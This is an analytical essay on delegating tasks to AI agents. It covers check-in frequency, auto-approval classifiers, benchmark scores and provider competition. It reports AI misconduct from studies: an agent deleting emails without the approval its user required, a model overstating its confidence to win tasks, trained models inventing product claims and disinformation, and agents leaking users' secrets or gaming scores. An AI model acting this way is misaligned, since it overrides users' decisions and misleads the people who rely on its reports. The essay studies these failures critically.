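Agents are also likely to override generous instructions by mistake more often than they soften tough ones. A tenant whose agent wrongly overrides a generous wish gets a lower rent and may never learn why, while a tenant whose agent wrongly softens a tough instruction gets a higher rent and will probably complain. Both agents have failed their principals, but users and providers are much more likely to notice and correct the second mistake. Agents that treat generous instructions as errors could therefore become more common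 even if no user asked for one.

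## Why agents may ask their users less often

Lena's agent could settle most doubts about her landlord by asking Lena. But stopping to ask takes time, and agents that ask less may do better against rivals. If so, agents may stop asking even when their users would have liked to be asked.

### What a check-in is worth

A check-in lets the user catch a mistake before it does any harm. It can also reveal a preference the user never stated. Lena, for example, may not realise that she minds threatening to leave until her agent proposes it. A user who sees some of the agent's decisions along the way also learns how good they are.

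At least in programming, agents seem to ask users what they want more often than they ask for permission. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classifies the reasons why Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stops work. The most common reason, at 35% of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, compared with 11% to get approval before acting.

Each question takes the user's attention, and the offer may disappear while the agent waits for an answer. Asking can also weaken the agent's bargaining position because, as Schelling observed, a delegate who cannot concede is harder to pressure.

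A small model shows how these costs compare with the benefit. All its figures are illustrative. Tom's agent finds a used bicycle for $160, and Tom would have paid $200. With probability 95% the bicycle is sound and he gains $40. Otherwise it turns out to be stolen, and he loses the $160 and $40 worth of time. Tom always spots a bad deal if his agent asks him, but the agent can't tell. His average gain is

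- without asking: 0.95 × $40 − 0.05 × $200 = $28
- with asking, if the bicycle is still for sale: 0.95 × $40 = $38

Asking Tom therefore removes an expected error cost of $10. But he takes an hour to reply, and someone else may buy the bicycle first. The *hazard* is the rate at which this happens. If the hazard is *h* per hour, the chance that the bicycle is sold before Tom replies is 1 − e^(−*h*).

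With a hazard of 0.1, the chance of losing a deal worth $38 during the delay is about 9.5%. The expected loss is about $3.60, so asking is worthwhile. With a hazard of 1, the chance is about 63% and the expected loss is $24, so it isn't. Asking breaks even at a hazard of about 0.3.

Tom can reduce the cost by answering faster. If he replied within six minutes, a hazard of 1 per hour would cost him only $3.60. Many purchases aren't urgent, because a shop with a hundred identical bicycles will still have one in an hour. The pressure to act without asking applies to things that only one buyer can have, such as a second-hand bicycle, a flat or the last appointment of the day.

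### When rivals stop asking

The hazard depends on how other people's agents behave. Suppose Tom's agent finds the bicycle first, and rival agents then find it at a rate of one per hour. A rival that asks its own user also has to wait an hour, so it can't overtake Tom. A rival that doesn't ask buys the bicycle at once. If one rival in ten doesn't ask, the hazard is 0.1, and if none of them asks, it is 1. Each user who turns off check-ins raises the risk of asking for everyone else, and once about 30% of rivals have stopped asking, Tom does better if his agent stops too.

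Agents that arrive second have the strongest reason to start buying without asking their users. If a rival agent asks its user while Tom's agent is waiting for his answer, Tom answers first and takes the bicycle if it is sound. If the rival buys immediately instead, its user gains $28 on average.

Each sound bicycle goes to the first agent that finds it, whether all the agents ask their users or none do. But buyers gain an average of $38 if all the agents ask and $28 if none do, because then nobody checks for stolen bicycles. When no agents ask, thieves also find more buyers, though honest sellers get their money an hour sooner.

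People with a lot to lose from a bad deal should be the last whose agents stop asking them. Even with a hazard of 1, asking is worthwhile if a bad deal would cost the user more than about $480.

### The speed race on stock exchanges

Financial firms already compete this way. In high-frequency trading, computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. Exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive. When news changes what a share is worth, offers posted a moment earlier are out of date, and the first trader to reach them profits at the expense of whoever posted them. Those who post offers protect themselves by giving all investors slightly worse prices.

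In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Cramton, Budish and Shim argued that this race is a symptom of flawed market design. Romero summarises their evidence in *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (2015). As traders became much faster, a typical opportunity went from lasting 97 milliseconds to lasting 7, but the profit from it stayed about the same. Investors gain little from a price that adjusts a few milliseconds sooner.

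*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured races between high-frequency traders using exchange messages, which include failed attempts to trade and so show who lost. It found about one race a minute for each share in London's FTSE 100 index, most often lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth only half the smallest possible price step, but races made up about 20% of trading volume and were worth roughly $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. The paper estimates that ending them would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%.

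As a remedy, Cramton and colleagues proposed the *frequent batch auction*, in which the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then executes them together at a single price. Arriving first within a batch brings no advantage, so traders have to compete on price. A second-hand marketplace could similarly collect offers for an hour and then let the seller choose, so Tom would lose nothing by taking 50 minutes to reply.

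*A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) explains why large exchanges have not switched to trading in batches. Exchanges sell speed, in the form of fast data and space for traders' computers next to their own. The three main American exchange groups earned an estimated $675 million to $790 million from this in 2015. The first exchange to switch to batches would win business, but others would copy it, and then all of them would lose their income from speed. A small intervention by a regulator might be enough to start the change, such as giving the first exchange to switch a short period of exclusivity. A marketplace that sold early access to its listings would have the same reason to keep its buyers competing on speed.

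Traders had to pay for their speed, whereas Tom's agent can become an hour faster for free by skipping a question. But agents will race only if the market rewards whoever is first, and the evidence that markets of AI agents do this is mixed. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with the agents of restaurants and contractors. Every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. A restaurant's agent that paused to consult the owner would have lost most of its customers.

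More capable models may be less hasty. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels. Only five, mostly small ones, nearly always took the first hotel listed, while most of the others weighed price and quality. But the models saw all the hotels at once, so the experiment does not show whether an agent that already had one good offer would wait for a second.

### How carefully people check

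The model assumes that Tom catches every bad deal. Programmers, who have worked with agents for longer than most people, catch far fewer. Claude Code originally asked before each action by default, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

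Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one request changed into a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users.

If Tom caught only 13.6% of bad deals, asking him would save $1.36 instead of $10. Asking would then be worthwhile only if the chance of losing the bicycle was below 5%, so even the slow market, with its hazard of 0.1, would be too fast. People who approve deals carelessly therefore have a reason to give up check-ins even when there is very little competition.

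Many programmers no longer have their coding agents ask for permission. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions now start with permission requests switched off. In an earlier study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approvals about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions.

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. A separate AI classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or outside the user's own systems. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Anthropic announced in October that most Claude apps would also get this default. Willison (2026), in the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that constant requests for approval wear people down. But he noted that 11%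 of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results.

A classifier like this does only part of the job of a check-in. It can flag deleting a database as dangerous, but it can't determine that Lena would never threaten her landlord. If providers of personal agents replace questions with automatic safety checks, users could be safer from disasters but less able to express their wishes.

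### Approving a plan

People pay more attention to bigger questions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes Plan Mode, in which Claude Code sets out everything it intends to do before it starts. The user can edit the plan, approve it as a whole and still interrupt later. Anthropic reported in August that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some rejections may only be requests for small changes, but people are clearly reading the plans.

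A plan would suit Tom because he can approve it before any bicycle turns up. He might tell his agent to pay no more than $170, to insist on a proof of purchase and to collect only in daylight. Suppose these conditions catch half of the bad deals. Tom's average gain is then:

| What the agent does | No rivals | Hazard of 0.1 | Hazard of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about each bicycle | $38 | $34.40 | $14 |
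| Follows an approved plan | $33 | $33 | $33 |
| Never asks | $28 | $28 | $28 |

In the fast market, the plan is worth $5 more than never asking and $19 more than asking each time. In the slow market, asking each time is still slightly better. An agent could also follow the plan and ask only about surprises.

Plans have drawbacks that the table leaves out. An overly strict condition also rules out good bicycles, and in the experiment by Schotter and colleagues, negotiations failed more often when people could instruct their agent only once. A plan protects Tom only if the agent follows it. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes an agent, built on the open-source system OpenClaw, that deleted emails even though its user, an AI security researcher at Meta, had told it to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval.

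### Agents that overstate their confidence

The best time for an agent to ask is when it has doubts, and Anthropic is reportedly working on when negotiating agents should ask their users. Based on the figures above, Tom's agent should ask if it thinks the chance of a bad deal is over 2% in the slow market, or over 11% in the fast one. Claude Code already behaves somewhat like this. Anthropic found that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and says it trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations.

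But an agent that asks only when in doubt must be honest about its doubts. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) examines what happens if an agent gains from sounding sure. In its model, a user can do a task herself or pay an agent to do it. The agent alone knows whether it is likely to succeed, and it reports either high or low confidence to her. It gets its fee even if it fails, but after a failure she may not trust it next time.

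In one formal model, honest reporting of an agent's confidence cannot be an equilibrium. If the user believed the agent was always honest, she would blame any failure on bad luck, so the agent could claim high confidence on a hard task without damaging its reputation. The more the agent values today's fee over future ones, the more it tends to overstate its confidence.

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's position and told it its true chance of success. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They also gave it real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances. Outside the game, its average confidence was about 10 percentage points higher than its accuracy. The game's incentives doubled that gap and made its confidence a worse guide to which answers were right.

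A user who took the reports from the first experiment at face value would lose 68% of the possible gains from delegating. Scepticism would help only a little, because 71% of this loss comes from information that the reports no longer contain. If the agent claims high confidence on easy and hard tasks alike, even a sceptical user can't tell which tasks are hard.

The fee for being chosen gave the model an incentive that personal agents may not have. But a provider could unintentionally create a similar incentive by training agents to finish more tasks or keep users coming back. Suppose Tom's agent estimates a one-in-five chance that a bicycle is stolen. Asking him is worth about $12 to him even in the fast market, while buying without asking loses him $8 on average. An agent that hides its uncertainty would skip the most valuable questions.

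Competition could make this better or worse, because a provider has more reason to protect a reputation for honesty when it could keep its users for years than when it expects them to leave soon.

### Earned trust or competitive pressure

Agents may also ask less because they have become better. If only 1% of the deals Tom's agent found were bad, letting it buy without asking would earn him $37.60 on average, almost as much as the $38 he got from a worse agent that always asked and had no rivals. He would therefore be right to turn off most check-ins.

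Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the number of times they stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Experienced users interrupt Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks this is because experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That approach works well for software, which people can test and often repair, but it wouldn't let Lena stop a threat that her agent had already sent.

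Fatigue is another possible explanation, supported by the testers who grew less careful over a single session. A third is pressure to work faster. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, describes human review as a bottleneck once agents work for hours or several run at once. Anthropic reported that, among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users complete about 25% more code changes. These users chose auto mode and may have been more productive anyway, but a manager who compares teams will notice the difference.

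Error rates would help to show whether users accept fewer check-ins because they trust their agents or because they are under pressure. A provider could estimate these rates by showing users a random sample of the actions their agents took without asking. If the reason is trust, mistakes should not become more common as check-ins decline, and users should keep the questions that guard against serious mistakes. If it is pressure, mistakes should increase, and users should keep giving up check-ins anyway.

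Comparing purchases with and without rival buyers would also help. Trust and fatigue should reduce check-ins about equally for a second-hand bicycle and for a new one that the shop has in stock, whereas pressure from other buyers should reduce them much more for the second-hand one. If buyers turned check-ins back on after a marketplace let them reserve an item for an hour, they had probably still wanted check-ins when they turned them off.

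Any such comparison has to account for who chose how often the agent asks. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, which the developer, the company offering the agent or the user may make. When OpenAI made dots less likely to repeat a request for permission, or Anthropic changed Claude Code's default, check-ins could fall for millions of people without any of them deciding to trust their agent more. The programming data also can't measure the effect of rival buyers, because a programmer who takes time to review a command doesn't risk losing it to someone else.

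## Choosing agents by their scores

Most people can't watch several personal agents at work before choosing one, so they go by a score, such as the average amount an agent saves its users, the share of its negotiations that end in a deal, or its place in a public ranking. Providers use similar figures to decide which version of an agent to release. Agents that score well then become more common, even if they do badly at something the score doesn't measure.

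Suppose two agents negotiate rents for tenants like Lena. Agent A saves its users $30 a month on average, but it annoys landlords by threatening that tenants will leave, and users would pay $25 a month to undo that harm. Agent B saves $20 and does no harm. A ranks first by savings, but it is worth only $5 a month to its users after subtracting the harm, so they would be $15 a month better off with B. Lena is unlikely to correct the ranking herself, because she sees the savings but not how her agent got them.

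### Goodhart's law

A score can be a good guide until people start choosing by it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* is now usually put more simply: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several ways this can happen.

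One form of the problem is selecting on noise. Every score is partly luck, and the top-ranked agent has usually had more luck than most. Suppose agents' true savings average $20, and luck accounts for half the variation in their scores. An agent that scores $30 will then save its next users only about $25 on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of the problem to beat, because anyone who knows how much luck is involved can lower the score to correct for it.

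That becomes harder if companies hide their failed attempts. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which people compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. The researchers also entered one of their own models twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between the two entries.

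If luck typically moves a score by 10 points, the better of two identical entries will score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, a competitor of the companies they criticise, but their test with identical models doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A provider of negotiating agents could likewise test dozens of versions and advertise the one with the highest average saving.

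A score can also stop being a good guide when agents push it beyond its usual range. Suppose an agent can save Lena up to $20 a month by finding out what similar flats cost and telling her landlord. This does no harm, so in this range a higher saving means a better agent. To save more, the agent has to make threats, and each extra dollar saved loses her $2.50 worth of goodwill. Agent B stops at $20, while Agent A goes on to $30 and does $25 of harm. An agent that saved $34 would do $35 of harm, so Lena would be better off with no agent. If most agents save less than $20 today, savings would look like an excellent measure in a study of existing agents.

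El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the score further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the probability of very large gaps between the score and the true goal. A score for rent negotiations is therefore riskier if it leaves out rare disasters, such as a tenant losing her home, than if it leaves out small annoyances.

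Finally, agents or their providers can game a score. Suppose a provider reports savings as the difference between the asking price and the price paid. An agent that buys Tom a bicycle listed at $300 for $220 scores $80 in savings, while one that finds an equally good bicycle listed at $180 and pays full price scores zero. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left deliberate gaming out of its results because the models it studied were not capable enough, but it is no longer safe to assume that models are incapable of it.

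### When weaker rewards are better

Economists found the same problem in how employers pay people. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several duties, only some of which an employer can measure. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Such pay may make teachers work harder, but it also draws effort away from teaching what the tests don't cover, such as curiosity and clear speech.

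Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary is willing to work eight hours a day and doesn't mind how she divides them. The school asks for four hours on test skills and four on everything else. If *t* hours on either are worth 10√*t* points to the pupils, the day is worth 20 + 20 = 40 points. The school then offers a bonus for test results, and she responds by working nine hours, all on test skills. Test results improve, but the day's total value to the pupils falls to 10√9 = 30 points.

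Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure one duty well and the worker responds strongly to rewards. In general, the harder it is to measure the other duties that compete for a worker's attention, the weaker the reward for the measured one should be. They offer this as one reason a magazine may pay a freelance writer by the word but a staff reporter a fixed salary.

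AI agents don't get tired or need wages, but their training can involve a similar trade-off. Lena's agent cannot threaten the landlord and also stay on good terms with him, so a strong reward for low rent encourages it to give up the relationship. A provider could weaken that reward, but this helps only if the agent would otherwise behave well, just as a fixed salary works only for a teacher who is willing to teach properly without a bonus. An agent that learned decent manners in earlier training may keep them if the provider doesn't then reward it heavily for winning.

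The paper also suggests two alternatives. An employer can forbid an activity that competes with the unmeasured duties, which for Lena's agent might mean a ban on threats to leave. Or the employer can split the work so that one person does the measurable tasks and another does the rest. An agent could find comparable flats, which is easy to check, while Lena talks to the landlord herself.

### Surgeons and their report cards

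New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added figures for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but doctors can see signs of illness that databases don't record. A surgeon could therefore improve his figures by operating better or by turning away patients who were likely to die.

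*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those elsewhere from 1987 to 1994, measuring illness by hospital use in the previous year. After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were about 4% to 5% less ill by this measure, relative to other states. Heart attack patients in general had not become healthier, so the change came from whom surgeons chose to operate on. In a survey the paper cites, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

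Sicker heart attack patients did worse as a result. The share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and more of them had another heart attack. The evidence on deaths was mixed. Healthier patients had more operations and did slightly better. Hospital spending rose for both groups.

The report cards also led more of the sickest patients to go to teaching hospitals, which probably suited them better. Dranove and colleagues still conclude that patients were worse off overall, at least in the short run. Their data cover at most four years of report cards, and better surgeons might have attracted more patients over a longer period.

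Meanwhile, the published measure improved. Deaths within a year of bypass surgery fell by about one percentage point relative to other states. Earlier studies had treated a similar fall as evidence of better care. A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Of 1,000 patients, 800 are fairly healthy and have a 2% risk of dying after surgery. The other 200 are very ill in ways the records don't show, and their risk is 10% with surgery and 15% without.

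| | Deaths after surgery | Death rate after surgery | Deaths among all 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons operate on everyone | 36 | 3.6% | 36 |
| Surgeons refuse the 200 sickest | 16 | 2.0% | 46 |

Personal agents could pick their cases too. An agent ranked by the share of negotiations it wins could decline to help a tenant who is behind on her rent, or advise her not to negotiate. Dranove and colleagues found the harm because they looked at all heart attack patients, not only those who had surgery. A ranking of agents would likewise need to count every job users offered them, including the ones they turned down.

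### Training agents to win an audience

A provider that trains an agent on its score can change how the agent behaves. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to win over audiences in three simulations. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts about news stories. Each simulation used 1,024 real product descriptions, biographies or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

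Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 characters. The model in training wrote two versions of each message, and every character commented on both and chose one. El and Zou used two training methods. *Rejection fine-tuning* trained the model to imitate the version that most characters preferred, along with the reasoning that had led to it, and discarded the other. *Text feedback* also trained the model to predict the characters' comments. El and Zou instructed the models to be truthful, but neither method rewarded truthfulness.

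After training with text feedback, Qwen beat its untrained version in 50.5% of the sales contests, 53.0% of the election contests and 57.5% of the social media contests. The figures for Llama were 55.9%, 54.9% and 52.4%. El and Zou had GPT-4o check the messages for five kinds of problem before and after training:

| Simulation | Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Misrepresents the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
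| Elections | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections | Populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | Encourages harmful behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. In one pitch, a model claimed that a watch case was made of soft silicone, which the product description never mentioned. In a post about a bombing, a model changed a death toll of at least 78 to 80. Nobody had asked the models to make up these details, and they were free to win in other ways.

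The paper's headline figures make the changes sound larger than they are. The 188.6% increase in disinformation is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% on social media, or from about 17 posts to 49, which is too large to put down to chance. In sales, however, Qwen went from about 9 misleading pitches to 13 and Llama from about 23 to 27, and differences this small could easily be luck. The paper's summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but Llama made that gain with rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise came from text feedback.

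El and Zou repeated the simulations with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of by life stories. Training again produced more wins, and misrepresentation and populist rhetoric again rose on average. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The kinds of bad conduct that are rewarded therefore depend on the audience.

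To see whether real people would agree with the simulated ones, El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions by Llama. Participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost the same share as in the simulation. This confirms that the training made the pitches more attractive, but it doesn't show that false claims were the reason. Participants also only said which description would make them more likely to buy.

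The simulated customers never received a product, so they couldn't return a plastic case sold as silicone or leave a bad review, as a real customer could. They also couldn't check the pitch's claims. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish sellers for invented claims, which would reduce the problem. They also point out that a shopper may soon have an AI agent choose for her, in which case a seller who trains against simulated customers is training against something close to the real buyer. Her agent would then need to check claims before paying, because complaining afterwards wouldn't spare her the trouble of a bad purchase.

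The study gives limited support to the worry's fourth premise. Training on approval alone can increase dishonesty that nobody requested, at least in small models, but the increases were uneven and mostly modest.

### What negotiation benchmarks count

Researchers compare agents with *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had nine models buy and sell real products, including cars, electronics and houses. They scored buyers by the discount they got and sellers by total profit, and also reported how often sellers closed a deal.

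Even on these few measures, different models came first. GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per completed sale but completed few sales, while GPT-4.1 made the most money overall. OpenAI's o3 got buyers the largest discounts, yet it went over the user's budget in 2.7% of cases, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. Qwen2.5-7B overspent most often, in 11.8% of cases.

Zhu and colleagues separately counted several other mistakes that lost users money or time. Some sellers' agents sold below cost, some buyers' agents paid more than the listed price, and some pairs haggled for 30 rounds without agreeing or walking away. Agents with generous budgets also settled too early, and their discounts were up to 9 percentage points smaller than those of agents with tight budgets. An agent that got a good price by telling the seller about its user's divorce would not have been counted as making a mistake.

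*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) also sets out to count that kind of failure. Its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, has 1,764 scenarios, such as disputed refunds and rental deposits, and bases its scoring on the duties that a human agent owes under American law. An agent achieves "faithful success" if it reaches a deal within its user's limits, or walks away when no such deal exists, and never reveals the user's secrets or acts without the user's approval. A simple program plays the user, and the agent can consult it. The program may refuse to share a document, and in 30% of the scenarios it tightens the user's limit partway through.

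The other side follows a fixed script, so Liu could measure how much an agent loses by giving away information. If an agent reveals the least its user will accept, it gets exactly that. A simple rule-based agent won 70% of the available gain, but it won nothing once Liu added one sentence that revealed its limit. Liu notes that today's AI opponents bargain less aggressively and often fail to exploit such information.

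Among 17 models that anyone can download, faithful success ranged from 6% to 75%, compared with 92% for the rule-based agent. Of all agreements, 48% broke at least one duty, but a score that only counted agreements would have treated these as successes.

| Conduct | *The Automated but Risky Game* | SovereignNegotiation-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gets good terms | Main score | Reported separately |
| Breaks the user's limit | Reported separately | Counts as failure |
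| Reveals private facts | Not counted | Counts as failure |
| Acts without required approval | Not counted | Counts as failure |
| Leaves useful evidence, such as a receipt, unused | Not counted | Reported separately |
| Lies to the other side | Not counted | Not yet counted |
| Damages a relationship | Not counted | Not counted |

One of Liu's results supports using simple scores. Ranking the models by how often they reached a deal gave nearly the same order as ranking them by faithful success, with a correlation of 0.90, because weak models tended to be bad at both. The model with the most deals was also the most faithful. There were exceptions lower in the ranking, such as Granite-4.2-30B, which closed slightly more deals than Gemma-4-E4B (70% against 68%) but had a lower rate of faithful success (40% against 54%), mainly because it revealed its user's limit far more often.

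The two rankings may not always match this closely. As far as the study shows, nobody had trained these models to close as many deals as possible on this test. If providers started to, they could raise the deal rate by having agents reveal more or ask less, and the rankings could diverge, as they do for Lena once savings pass $20.

### Whether broader scores help

The obvious remedy for a narrow score is to add an estimate of what it leaves out, which need not be exact. If a ranking subtracted just over 40% of the harm that agent A does to relationships, A's score would fall below B's $20. A short survey of landlords might estimate that harm accurately enough.

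But a third agent may then score highest. Agent C saves $28 a month and doesn't harm relationships, but it gives its users' personal details to landlords, which costs the users $16.

| | Savings | Savings minus harm to relationships | Real value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | $30 | $5 | $5 |
| Agent B | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Agent C | $28 | $28 | $12 |

The broader score ranks C first instead of A. The harm is now to users' privacy instead of their relationships, but they are still $7 better off than with A. If C's carelessness cost them $25 instead, C would be worth only $3 to them, and the broader score would have left them worse off. Adding a measure therefore helps if the harms that remain uncounted are smaller than those it removes, which is a good reason to measure the largest harms first.

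Liu saw something similar when he tried to improve the model Qwen3.5-9B. A program meant to block unauthorised commitments stopped nearly all of them, but the model revealed as many secrets as before. Instructions from another benchmark reduced breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal dropped from 59% to 26%, and faithful success fell by 7 percentage points.

Some duties work better as requirements than as parts of a total score. If a ranking adds everything up, an agent can make up for leaking a medical record by saving its user another $50. In SovereignNegotiation-Bench, one breach makes the whole negotiation a failure. But an agent that barely meets the user's limit gets the same success as one that gets her an excellent deal, so someone choosing an agent would still want to see the savings.

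When nobody can measure something that matters, such as whether a landlord is still friendly with a tenant, people can put less weight on the score. Lena could rule out agents that save less than $18 a month, then choose among the rest by asking friends who have used them for a year or more. Agent A would gain no advantage from its extra $10, and neither would a provider that trained its agent to make threats to get it.

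## Whether competition between providers keeps agents faithful

If Lena learns that her agent steers her towards companies that pay its provider, she can switch to another agent. Providers therefore have a reason to build agents that serve users well. This pressure works on faults that users notice. Robb's keyboard sale made the news, and any rival whose agent asks before giving out an address could use the story in its advertising. It is less clear whether competition corrects faults that users don't notice or that every provider shares.

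### Biased advisers whose biases cancel

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that, under certain conditions, competition between providers can serve a user as well as a perfectly faithful AI model would, even if every provider is biased.

One example is a doctor who asks several AI models which drug to prescribe. Each provider wants patients to recover, but also gains if the doctor picks a particular company's drug. A single model would therefore give her slanted advice. But the companies gain sales at each other's expense, so averaging the providers' interests cancels the biases and leaves the doctor's own interest.

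In the formal setup, a user has to choose an action without knowing some fact, such as which drug suits a patient. The providers' models have more information than she does. Each provider first fixes how its model will respond in any conversation, much as a company does when it releases a model. The user knows how each model behaves, talks to them all and then acts. Her action affects every provider, whichever model she listened to.

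Let *u* be the user's payoff from an action, given the unknown fact, and let *U*₁ to *U*ₖ be the payoffs of the *k* providers, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The condition is that there are weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every possible fact

- | *w*₁*U*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c* − *u* | ≤ ε

ε is the largest gap between the user's interests and the best available mix of the providers' interests. In every equilibrium, the user's average payoff is at most 2ε below what she would get from a perfectly faithful model.

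The proof relies on the fact that any provider could replace its model with a perfectly faithful one, and the user would then do as well as she can, whichever provider did it. In equilibrium, no provider gains by making this change, so each likes the current outcome at least as much as the faithful one. The current outcome must therefore also score at least as high on any weighted average of the providers' interests. Since the average used here is always within ε of the user's interests, the current outcome is at most 2ε worse for her than the faithful one, with a gap of up to ε for each of the two outcomes.

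This version assumes that a faithful model could tell the user exactly which action is best. The result also holds without that assumption if she tests all the models and then uses only the best one, as an employer might before signing a contract.

Having several advisers may not help a person if each adviser ignores the others. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The accused is guilty with probability two thirds. The judge reaches the right verdict every time if each lawyer takes the other's strategy into account, but only two thirds of the time if each plans as though the other didn't exist, which is no better than convicting everyone.

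### Biases that every provider shares

Suppose Tom can buy a bicycle from either of two shops. One provider earns a $40 commission if he buys from the first shop, and another provider earns $40 if he buys from the second. Both also want him to get good value. If we average the two providers' interests, the commission is worth $20 whichever shop he chooses, so the commissions don't favor either shop. If the first provider's agent hid a better offer at the second shop, the second provider would gain by pointing it out.

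Now suppose both providers earn $40 from a purchase at either shop and nothing if Tom buys from Nadia, whose bicycle is occasionally worth $10 more to him than anything in the shops. Both providers still prefer that he buy from a shop, and neither gains by mentioning her. Every mix of their interests overvalues the shops by $40 compared with Nadia. The constant can spread that error evenly between the shops and Nadia, which leaves an ε of $20. The theorem then guarantees only that Tom will be at most $40 worse off than with a faithful agent, so he could still miss the full $10 he would have gained from the better bicycle.

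Providers of personal agents may well share biases like this. Any company that makes its money from advertising or commissions gains when its users buy something, and none earns a commission when its agent advises a user to keep her old phone.

Collina and colleagues suggest another way to meet their condition. If providers all aim for the user's interests and err at random, the errors should cancel out across enough models. By their formula, 415 independently trained models would be enough to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95% probability, for a choice among ten actions when ten different facts are possible. Fewer might be enough, but today's agents run on a handful of base models, whose errors are unlikely to be independent.

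The paper's experiments test whether good mixes exist. In one, an AI model judged 1,000 moral scenarios, and its answers stood in for the user's views. Collina and colleagues then created 100 slightly different advisers by rewording the model's instructions. The best weighted mix had about 52% less squared error than the best single adviser. In a similar test with film ratings, where the target was real viewers' average ratings, the best mix cut the error by about 71%. A plain average of the film advisers did worse than the best one alone, so the weights matter. Mixes of nine language models also matched individual Americans' survey answers better than any single model did.

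However, none of these advisers had anything to sell. A shared interest in sales does not cancel out across advisers the way random differences in wording tend to. In simulated markets with up to six providers, the user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and adding a second provider usually helped her considerably.

The theorem also requires a great deal of the user, who must know how every model behaves and draw the right conclusions from what it tells her. But it leaves out the simplest competitive pressure, because it assumes that providers care about what the user does but not about whether she picks their product. In a real market, a provider whose agent mentioned Nadia's bicycle might lose a $40 commission but gain a loyal subscriber. This will happen only if Tom can recognise the better agent and switch to it, and if the provider profits from telling him about the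 other agent's bias.
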